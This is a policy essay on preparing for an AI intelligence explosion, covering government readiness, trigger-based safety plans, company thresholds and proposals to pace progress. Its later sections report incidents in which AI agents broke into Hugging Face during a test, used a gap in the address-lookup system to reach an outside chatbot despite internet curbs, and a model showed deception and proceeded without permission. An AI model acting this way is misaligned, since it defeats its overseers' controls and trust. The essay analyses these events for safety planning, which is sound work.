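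Chan and colleagues want governments to keep emergency plans for several kinds of extreme progress, including sudden job losses, international instability and a loss of control over AI. They also suggest bringing AI safely into government work so that officials can respond faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. Governments would need to prepare by changing their procurement rules, making confidentiality agreements with developers and training staff.

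Other proposals protect people from their own government. A government that has much better AI than its courts, legislature and citizens have could escape their control. Chan and colleagues suggest buying AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, requiring AI systems to follow the law, and giving citizens' groups timely access to AI that can detect and document abuses. Such safeguards can take years to establish, and they are probably easier to agree on now, while no party knows who would benefit from leaving them out.

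In RAND's report on AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they recommend the same approach to AI. They would time each policy according to the evidence relevant to it. Investment in innovation should continue whatever the forecast. Security measures should depend on what AI can do and whether it changes the balance between attackers and defenders, and workforce policy can respond to job losses as they appear.

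In their later paper on self-improving AI, Sarma and colleagues propose policies meant to work well across a range of development paths. One problem they identify exists on all of these paths. AI research agents inside a company have access to its most sensitive code, data and models, so an intruder who took over one agent could subtly influence the systems it helps build. Better security for these agents would be worthwhile even if AI progress never sped up again.

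### The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

The most detailed programme is an August 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), which makes 23 recommendations for the United States. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they are not certain slowing AI research would do more good than harm. They therefore looked for low-regret measures, which cost little or pay for themselves even if no takeoff comes.

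IFP uses five criteria to assess measures. A measure should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up. It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. It should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create regulatory powers that someone is likely to misuse. IFP's recommendations cover seven areas.

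| Area | Recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies publish data on their automation of research |
| Government capacity | 3 | More staff for the federal AI testing centre |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for a period of very rapid progress |
| Verification technology | 6 | A pilot data centre whose use outsiders can check |
| Resilience | 2 | Repairing weaknesses in widely used software |
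| Lead over China | 7 | Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China |

**Technical staff.** IFP wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to have 184 staff, some of them working inside AI companies, and at least $84 million a year. The centre would report directly to a senior official. At a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, the budget is worthwhile if having these staff in place would reduce the damage from a badly handled onset by about $1.7 billion. At 1 percent, the reduction would need to be $8.4 billion, which is still small compared with the cost of a pandemic. The calculation excludes the value of the staff's work in years without an onset.

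CAISI would also work with the companies on guidelines for what to do the day after an explosive rise in capabilities. The guidelines would cover how much human oversight automated research needs, and how to move researchers and computing power from the riskiest work to safety research and practical uses of existing AI. IFP doesn't expect anyone to follow them exactly. It sees the main value in government and industry planning together, which makes sense because the details would soon be out of date.

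**Verification technology.** Companies or countries that agreed to limit dangerous research would want to check on each other without revealing their secrets. They could measure a data centre's power use to infer what kind of work it is doing, or rerun a small sample of its computations. A trusted AI system could also inspect confidential files, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and erase its memory afterwards.

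None of these methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry, shared test equipment, and a contest with prizes for breaking mock agreements undetected or catching violators. A good cluster for prototyping might cost tens of millions of dollars. Without better tools, a reliable international agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or data centre closures.

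**Cybersecurity.** IFP estimates that Chinese models and open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) are about eight months behind the best American ones, and that AI's ability in cybersecurity doubles roughly every five months. Defenders with the best models would therefore have about three times the capability of attackers using the models that lag behind. That advantage is temporary and helps only organisations that repair their systems.

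The proposals include a three-year national effort to find and fix flaws in open-source software. If the trend continued, AI's ability in cybersecurity would grow about 150-fold over those three years, so software that passed inspection in the first month would need checking again long before the effort ended. IFP also suggests using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of critical code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of memory errors. The benefits of translation would last longer, because even a more capable attacker can't exploit a kind of error that the program no longer contains.

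**Biosecurity.** IFP wants $80 million a year for a warning system that looks for new pathogens in samples from travellers, wastewater and patients. IFP also proposes stockpiling respirators, keeping spare factories ready to make medicines, and testing ways of cleaning indoor air. The evidence that AI helps novices make biological weapons is still disputed. As of mid-2025, the measured effect was not significant, although models have since improved on every biology benchmark. But these measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so the case for them depends less on AI than the case for most other preparations does.

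The seven recommendations on China fit IFP's criteria least well. IFP argues that tighter controls on chips and better protection against copying could, at best, extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years, giving American companies time to be careful. But a lead improves safety only if the companies use that time to be careful. Two of the seven would make it easier to build power plants and data centres. If a shortage of computing power limits automated research, these two could bring the onset closer.

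Restricting China's access to chips could also make it harder to negotiate the joint guidelines that IFP wants. IFP points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear non-proliferation while competing elsewhere, so rivals can cooperate, though it may be difficult.

### Dean Ball's warning about rules built on fear

The policy analyst Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the debate about self-improving AI has become too extreme. In a November 2026 post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. As far as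 anyone knows, this has never happened.

Ball accepts METR's finding about Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR found faster improvement on "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that people did most of the specifying. This argument is weak because METR's phrase describes the tasks that models are getting better at, and these may not be the tasks that AI does in Anthropic's research.

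Other evidence supports his conclusion better. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those that involve writing code to run finished models. The RAND researchers found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested agents on more open-ended research. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and they left more than half of one of their budgets unspent. There were only two cases, and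 the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, the agents failed in judgement, which strong recursion would require.

Ball fears that alarm about strong recursion will lead governments to ban the weak kind. He compares this to the climate movement, which in his view went from opposing carbon emissions to treating energy use itself as a problem. He supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. But a ban on using AI to improve AI would also block safety work, since companies use AI to monitor their agents, strengthen their security and study how models work.

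His distinction matters a great deal for the risk of losing control, but less for speed, because AI can greatly accelerate research while people still choose its direction. Ball thinks weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year or so than any seen so far, and raise the risks in cryptography, biomedicine and chemistry. IFP's cybersecurity and biosecurity measures would be useful in that case too. Ball also supports outside evaluators inside the largest companies, disclosure of serious incidents, strong cybersecurity and audits. He and the advocates of preparation therefore disagree mainly about restrictions on research, and much less about the measures in this section.

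### The costs of preparing too early

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, Ball opposed binding safety standards for the time being. He doubted that officials could design them well, and he expected advanced AI to change both what standards could achieve and what they should aim for. A bad standard might make companies less safe.

He preferred private audits, in which an outside firm checks whether a company follows its own safety plan. He estimated that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1 percent of their revenue on average. An audit requirement should stay useful longer than a detailed rule, because companies can update their plans as AI changes. But a company can pass the audit by writing an undemanding plan and following it.

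More broadly, Ball told 80,000 Hours that he worries society will lock itself into a bad arrangement and bring about the outcome it fears. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect early rules to last, but see this as a reason to act. The last major treaty on outer space went almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so they want to influence the next one before it is signed. Their argument is strongest where governments are going to make rules anyway, as with space and autonomous weapons, while Ball's caution makes more sense where no rule is coming.

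**Powers open to abuse.** Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. The danger begins when the law passes, even if a takeoff is decades away. If the chance of onset is a constant 5 percent a year, the average wait is about 20 years, so many governments could misuse the power before anyone needs it. An expiry date would help, but a five-year law would have a 77 percent chance of expiring before the onset, so legislators would have to keep renewing it.

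Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at 20 percent. An official who accepted this forecast but told the public that a takeoff would come within five years would have an 80 percent chance of looking wrong, and could then lose credibility and support for later preparations. Zvi similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan should not assume superintelligence will arrive later than 2027, but should include a fallback in case it does.

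The best safeguard is to justify a measure by its benefits if no takeoff happens, as IFP's third criterion requires. An official can honestly justify a pathogen warning system as protection against the next natural pandemic. Verification technology is harder to justify this way because it has fewer other uses.

Advocates of preparation can also use Ball's worry to support their case. IFP argues that if a serious incident happens while the government is unprepared, public pressure could lead to badly designed measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. A government with expert staff and a plan would have better options. Some early preparation may therefore be the best way to avoid rules based on fear.

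### Resilience in place of a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Ball in rejecting plans built around a takeoff. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will probably spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that nobody can give a well-founded probability for an AI catastrophe. They therefore argue that governments should prefer policies that help under many views of AI's future.

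"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong, whatever the cause. It contrasts this with trying to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted companies. If those companies failed or abused their position, everyone else would have few defences. Drastic measures like this against superintelligence could therefore do serious harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

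Resilience is a very good guide for cybersecurity, public health and expertise in government, and much of IFP's programme follows the same principle. But factories and stockpiles take years to build, so how much to spend on them this year still depends on how soon they might be needed.

Resilience also works less well when attack is much easier than defence. IFP points out that biological attacks take less time and money than the defences against them, and that AI helps attackers more because they mostly lack knowledge, while defenders need factories and equipment. General resilience would do little to stop a company or government from using a sudden lead in AI to seize power. That danger needs specific safeguards, such as those Chan and colleagues propose.

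### Six measures compared

The table rates six measures, assuming work starts now. The lead times and ratings are rough judgements, since few of the proposals include a schedule. The last three columns give each measure's value under the three shapes of progress.

| Measure | Lead time | Cost if no takeoff comes | How fast it goes stale | Smooth acceleration | Repeated jumps | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
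| Government technical staff | 1–2 years | Low | Slowly, with regular retraining | High | High | Medium |
| Emergency plans | 6–12 months | Very low | Within a year | Medium | High | High |
| Medical countermeasures | 2–10 years | Low, as they help in natural pandemics | Slowly | High | High | Medium |
| Verification technology | 2–5 years | Medium | With new generations of chips | High | High | Low |
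| Income support | 1–3 years | Low until payments begin | Slowly | Medium | High | High |
| Defensive cybersecurity | Months to 3 years | Low, as it already pays off | Patches quickly, rewritten code slowly | High | Medium | Medium |

Technical staff are most useful under smooth acceleration, when they can follow the change and adjust other measures as it happens. If takeoff comes at a single threshold, they might see nothing unusual beforehand, although the government would still need their advice afterwards. Emergency plans are most useful in a sudden takeoff, because the government has to use whatever it has already written, whereas in a gradual one it can improve its plans along the way. Plans are cheap enough to rewrite every year.

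The ratings for verification technology vary the most. Under smooth acceleration or repeated jumps, governments may have time to negotiate an agreement that uses it. After a single threshold they might not, so the technology would help only if an agreement already existed. The sensible course is to pay for prototypes now and postpone the much more expensive work of installing equipment in every large data centre.

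A government can split income support in the same way, by passing the law and building a system to identify and pay people who lose their jobs, then starting payments only when they are needed. RAND's advice to respond to job losses as they appear works well if the losses build up slowly. But if most employers switch to AI within the same few months, as in the earlier example of an AI system that suddenly becomes cheaper than a worker, a government without a payment system in place could leave people without an income for a year or more.

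Medical countermeasures and cybersecurity are both less valuable if takeoff begins at a single threshold, because a far more capable AI might find attacks that nobody had prepared for. Broad defences would remain the most useful. For example, a respirator works against many airborne diseases, including ones that doctors have never seen.

Repeated jumps also create a budget problem. After three quiet years, a finance ministry will be tempted to let the stockpile expire and the experts leave, even though a plateau is the best time to prepare for the next jump. Congress could protect the measures that take longest to put in place by funding them for several years at a time, and review the faster ones every year.

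## Plans that start only when a threshold is crossed

Some responses to a takeoff, such as stopping a company's largest training runs, cost too much to keep up for years in case one comes. Many people who would oppose such a response today might accept it once AI progress had clearly begun to speed up. They could prepare it now and agree on a trigger, the observation that would start it. Chan and colleagues recommend this approach to governments because progress in an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking.

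Triggers are useful when nobody can predict the date of onset, because preparing to act usually costs much less than acting. Suppose a restriction on research costs 10 units a year to enforce and 1 unit a year to keep ready. If the onset has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, the average wait is 20 years. Imposing the restriction today would then cost about 200 units on average before the onset, compared with about 20 for keeping it ready.

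People who disagree about dates can also sign the same plan. Someone who expects the onset in 2027 can sign because they expect the commitment to take effect soon, and someone who expects it in 2060 can sign because they expect to give up very little before then. But a promise that requires nothing for years is easy to make carelessly. By the time a company nears the threshold at which it promised to pause, it may have a great deal to lose by pausing.

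### The parts of a working plan

A plan for a takeoff, like a town's flood plan, needs a measure to track, a level at which to act, someone who monitors the measure, safeguards that are already in place, and an official who can order a response at any hour. A large jump in technological progress can make any of these fail.

| Part | Example | How it can fail in a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Scores on an index of AI capability | No test covers the new ability |
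| Threshold | Progress at twice its earlier pace | One advance passes several thresholds |
| Measurement | A risk report every few months | The jump comes just after a report |
| Response | Better protection against theft of models | Building it takes longer than the time left |
| Authority | Someone who can stop a training run | Nobody has settled who may act within hours |

Measurement is often too slow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, calls for a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic determines between reports that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In Li and colleagues' test, the observer recognises an acceleration made of doubling steps with an average of 1.7 months remaining, and 30 days is more than half of that time.

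It also matters whether the people measuring the acceleration have the power to trigger the planned response. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, and in November it said the August report understated the acceleration. But under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, so METR can embarrass the company but can't trigger the response.

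### One jump across three thresholds

Suppose a plan has thresholds at 2, 4 and 8 times today's capability. Crossing each threshold triggers a different response. Each response takes four months to build, and the only available team can build only one at a time. The table applies this plan to the three curves of the 64-fold example.

| Event | Steady (month) | Accelerating (month) | Stepped (month) |
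|---|---|---|---|
| Capability reaches 2-fold | 4 | 7.1 | 20 |
| Capability reaches 4-fold | 8 | 12.6 | 20 |
| Capability reaches 8-fold | 12 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Third response is ready | 16 | 20.7 | 32 |

On the two gradual curves, the team finishes each response by the time it has to start the next. On the stepped curve, capability passes all three thresholds at once. The team finishes the first response in month 24, just as the second jump takes capability to 64 times its starting level. Hiring two more teams would allow all three responses to be finished in month 24, but still not before the second jump.

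The plan works on the stepped curve only if the responses are ready before the threshold is crossed. It also helps to attach several responses to one threshold, as Anthropic's policy does to some extent. Anthropic warns that faster AI research could make all the other dangers listed in the policy develop very quickly, so it recommends that developers at that threshold also guard against weapons misuse and against sabotage by AI systems. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* recounts a similar warning in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, that self-improving AI could gain abilities in a burst too fast for the company to react.

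### Observed or expected acceleration

A trigger based on observed acceleration is inherently late, because benchmarks measure models that already exist. It can also give false alarms, for example when one unusually good model is mistaken for a faster trend. A trigger based on expected acceleration leaves more time to prepare, but it misfires whenever the forecast is wrong, and outsiders may be unable to check the forecast.

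As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that an acceleration will begin within 12 months. Forecasters raise the alarm in 80 percent of the years when one is coming and in 20 percent of the others. Over 100 years, they would give an average of 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones. A test that waits for measured acceleration, with a 5 percent rate of both missed and false alarms, would give an average of 9.5 correct alarms and 4.5 false ones, but the correct alarms would come only after the acceleration had begun.

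On these numbers, more than two-thirds of the forecasters' alarms are false. Acting on them is still worthwhile if each timely response gains more than 2.25 times what a false alarm loses. Extra monitoring or an outside review could easily meet that standard, because a company can end either one a month later, losing little. Stopping all frontier training might not meet it. A sensible plan would therefore start small, reversible measures when forecasters raise an alarm and wait for measured acceleration before starting more disruptive ones, unless progress comes in such large steps that the measurement would arrive too late.

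A third kind of trigger takes effect when a company cannot show that a model is below the threshold. It requires neither a forecast nor proof of danger. But as models get close to a threshold, almost every new one will set off the trigger, so the company must be able to carry out the response repeatedly.

### Anthropic's threshold

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the simplest kind of plan. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this plan as a binary trigger under which the company would stop training once AI reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic replaced this rule with more flexible responses. One executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were racing ahead.

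In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the change by pointing out that the policy had always allowed revisions and had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on his post replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as a firm commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that people had relied on these promises, and that breaking them makes later agreements between companies and governments harder. Karnofsky's defence is partly right, because the policy did include the warning. But a trigger is useful to others only if they can count on the response, and they had less reason to count on it after February.

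The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's precautions are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment applies if competitors are close behind and careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

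"Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic can meet in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. If AI normally improves by a factor of 9 in a year, at double the pace it would improve by a factor of 81 (9 × 9), as much as in two normal years.

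The cause is hard to establish, even if METR is right to rule out training compute. Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that companies have also greatly increased the computing power they use to run models, and much of their research now depends on it. If a company buys chips and runs automated researchers on them, both the chips and the automation caused the progress that follows.

Anthropic revised the threshold in July, admitting that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The new wording excludes steady progress, even if that progress would be far slower without AI. Google DeepMind's reported trend would therefore not count. The change makes sense for a trigger meant to detect the onset of a takeoff, but it also shows that a company can redefine its own trigger a few months before it fires.

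In August, Anthropic said that it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows what happened next through the company's filings for its stock market listing. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

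METR had calculated that unpublished figures behind the August report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations thought it probably had not. A threshold of exactly 2 is far more precise than any available measurement, so the policy reasonably let the company act on expectations.

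But outsiders can't tell whether the expectation is sound. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when, and it had METR leave forecasts for future models out of the public report. The company also had mixed incentives. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the filing as a business plan that depends on AI improving AI, so the finding that should prompt more caution was also good news for investors.

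Anthropic made its announcement because it had already written down a threshold and the measures to take on reaching it. The measures include logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for threats, ambitious security research, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists these among the goals Anthropic will pursue whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, in October, almost three months ahead of schedule.

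The rest of the response was less complete. The plan worked much better for signaling when to act than for setting out what to do. On the day Anthropic said it had met the threshold, it also said it was still evaluating the implications, which it would have done earlier if its response had been fully prepared.

### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI first halted training in August 2026, after two events. In one of them, in July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. Staff then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. This response was mostly improvised. OpenAI's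 *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models and only in some cases to models the company uses internally.

The other event was a trigger OpenAI had set in advance. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This requirement did not depend on proof that Astra was dangerous or on an actual attack.

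OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Meanwhile, it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The old framework specified when OpenAI should slow down, but the company designed much of its response after reaching that point.

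Faced with the same evidence, OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, had argued days earlier that its safeguards were good enough to continue without a pause, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. When each company sets its own trigger, only one may slow down in response to a danger the whole industry shares.

The second halt began with a failure of the new safeguards. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the training run did not stop automatically as expected, and that staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged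 the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had said its teams should pause for any likely violation of a critical security boundary unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company as saying that it decided on the wider pause after stopping the original run. So OpenAI had a planned response for the individual run, but that response failed, and the company improvised the wider pause.

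The wider pause lasted 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a central "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's further model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. It acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a job has no working shutdown of its own. This is an improvement, but the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, and in September staff took much longer than that to decide whether to give one.

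OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another change that may cope better with jumps. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release. This works even if nobody notices a jump, because the model doesn't move to the next stage until someone makes the case for it. OpenAI had already taken a similar approach when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, tests found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to go ahead without permission. However, reviews between stages protect the public better than they protect the laboratory, since a model can gain a dangerous ability during training, before anyone reviews it.

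### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order from the same month called for a much milder, voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

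The legal power already existed, but its use looks improvised because a voluntary framework gives no rule for a compulsory withdrawal. Officials may have had an unpublished threshold. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

Anthropic had a public indicator and threshold but had not firmly committed to stopping when it reached the threshold. The government could take a model off the market but had not published a measure that developers could use to predict when it would do so. Unless the threshold is public, companies can't prepare for it and outsiders can't judge whether officials are applying it fairly.

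### Drafting laws before a crisis

The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones found in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policies usually change very little for long periods and then change a great deal at once. They change little because institutions keep their habits, groups that benefit from the existing rules defend them, and officials can attend to only a few problems at a time. A shift in public opinion or in which party holds power can suddenly overcome these obstacles. Later research found the same pattern in international organisations, including the United Nations and the African Union. But Michael Givel found in 2006 that tobacco policy in the American states had not changed this way between 1990 and 2003, despite a major campaign against smoking.

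If AI law follows the usual pattern, a response that needs new legislation has to wait for political attention, which may not come when the law is needed. Legislators can prepare by having a draft ready. If public alarm after an incident lasts six months and a careful law takes a year to write, a legislature that starts writing after the incident will either miss its chance or pass a careless law.

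A government that hasn't drafted its own rules will probably start from the proposals of the companies it means to regulate. OpenAI, for example, is pushing for mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI systems can do, and has backed four California bills in the meantime. Its proposals may be good.

A crisis can also produce a bad law because people concentrate on the latest accident. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a legislature might have restricted AI agents' internet access and ignored automated research that doesn't need it. The ban on using AI to improve AI that Ball worries about is also most likely in the weeks after a frightening incident. Drafting in advance gives critics time to find such mistakes. But a government could still misuse a standing power, and a draft from 2026 may fit the AI systems of 2029 badly.

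Narrow powers reduce both dangers. Chan and colleagues suggest working out procedures with data centre operators in advance, including ways to pause particular AI research jobs. Such a pause would be far less sweeping than withdrawing a finished model from every customer. A law could require an outside body to confirm that a company had crossed the threshold, and could end each pause order after 30 days unless the legislature renewed it. Chan and colleagues also recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. These take a few days and could reveal in advance the kind of confusion that kept OpenAI's September run going for two and a half hours.

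## Whether to slow or pace the acceleration itself

With doubling steps, the observer in Li and colleagues' test has less than two months left once the acceleration is clear. Few laws or safeguards can take effect that fast. Some people therefore want to deliberately limit how fast frontier AI capability grows, which they call pacing, so that the months after the onset become years.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that competition keeps any company or country from slowing alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

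*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Dean Ball worries about rules built on fear, but he signed because he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for slowing down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on superintelligence, objected that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean anything from a hacked company to human extinction. The wording probably had to be that vague to attract so many signatures. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more direct. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as believing that no laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for much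 longer.

The Institute for Progress prefers a narrower version. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, Fist and Khan would first specify which kinds of automated research are severely risky, and at what level. Above that level, companies would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research and practical uses of existing AI. This need not slow innovation overall, since the same people and chips could speed up other fields. But they leave the thresholds to later analysis, and Anthropic's trouble with its own threshold suggests that setting them is the hardest part.

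### Plan A

The most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends a course called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario assumes that the American government acts wisely, but has every other country follow its own interests and cheat when it can.

The agreement at the centre of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* would give the two countries joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is possible because only a few factories make them. The countries would trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, and the planners estimate that this would find 98.5 percent of them. All these chips would go into licensed data centres that the other country's inspectors can monitor. The monitoring technology would take one or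 two years to develop. China has a reason to sign because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position.

Plan A also has to end within a decade or two. Arms control agreements rarely last; the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5 percent of chips might reach an intelligence explosion with them in a little over a decade. Chips and methods also keep improving, so a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous system. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, considers the agreement's collapse a bigger danger than secret projects.

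### Levers that one country could use

A week after the employees' letter, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested four ways the United States could start pacing AI development alone.

| Option | Example of the rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Companies can stockpile training data for later |
| Compute floors | At least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes at low capability levels |
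| Model lag | AI research may use only models at least nine months old | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | At most 1 percent existential risk per company per month | Depends on the assessors' judgement |

Regulators can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and much work does both. The publication rule solves this problem by requiring a company to publish everything it does with the safety share. The company then gains little by using that share to get ahead, because its competitors get the results too. But it may keep its best methods out of the safety experiments, making those experiments less relevant.

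The model lag sets a minimum delay in the feedback loop. In the delayed equation of Li and colleagues, a nine-month delay leaves software quality at only about five times its starting level after 18 months, by which time their smooth example without a delay would already have exploded. The lag is also politically attractive because, if automated research turns out to add little speed, little is lost by banning the use of the newest models for it.

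Another option is to cap capability growth directly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes OpenAI's leaders, who once suggested an agreed yearly limit. Such a cap suits progress in 1 percent steps, because a company can stop as it nears the limit. It fails if one discovery multiplies capability eightfold, because the company finds out that it has broken the limit only after testing the result. A minimum interval still helps in that case by delaying the next jump.

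The risk cap limits the danger most directly, but 1 percent a month is very high. Three companies at that limit would together run about a 42 percent risk of catastrophe over 18 months, or about 60 percent if the takeoff lasted 30 months. A monthly cap therefore also needs a limit on total risk, or companies could comply by spreading the danger over a longer period.

### How much effort would have to move to safety

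Li and colleagues calculated how much of an automated research workforce would have to leave capability research to prevent an explosion. In their model, the share that stays has to shrink as software quality rises, in proportion to

A^(−(1 − 1/r))

where A is quality relative to today. With r at 1.386, the share has to halve each time quality grows twelvefold. Capability then keeps doubling every 4.5 months instead of accelerating.

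| Software quality | Months from start | Share diverted from capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 15 | 47% |
| 100 times | 30 | 72% |
| 1,000 times | 45 | 85% |

The required share depends heavily on r, which nobody knows well. At ten times today's capability, the share is 19 percent if r is 1.1 and 68 percent if r is 2. A regulator could avoid estimating r by watching the doubling time and raising the share whenever that time shortened, though this works only if the steps are small enough to measure.

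In this model, diverting a constant share of the workforce delays the explosion but can't prevent it. Diverting half moves it from 17 months away to about 44 months, and diverting 90 percent moves it to about 35 years, which for most practical purposes amounts to prevention.

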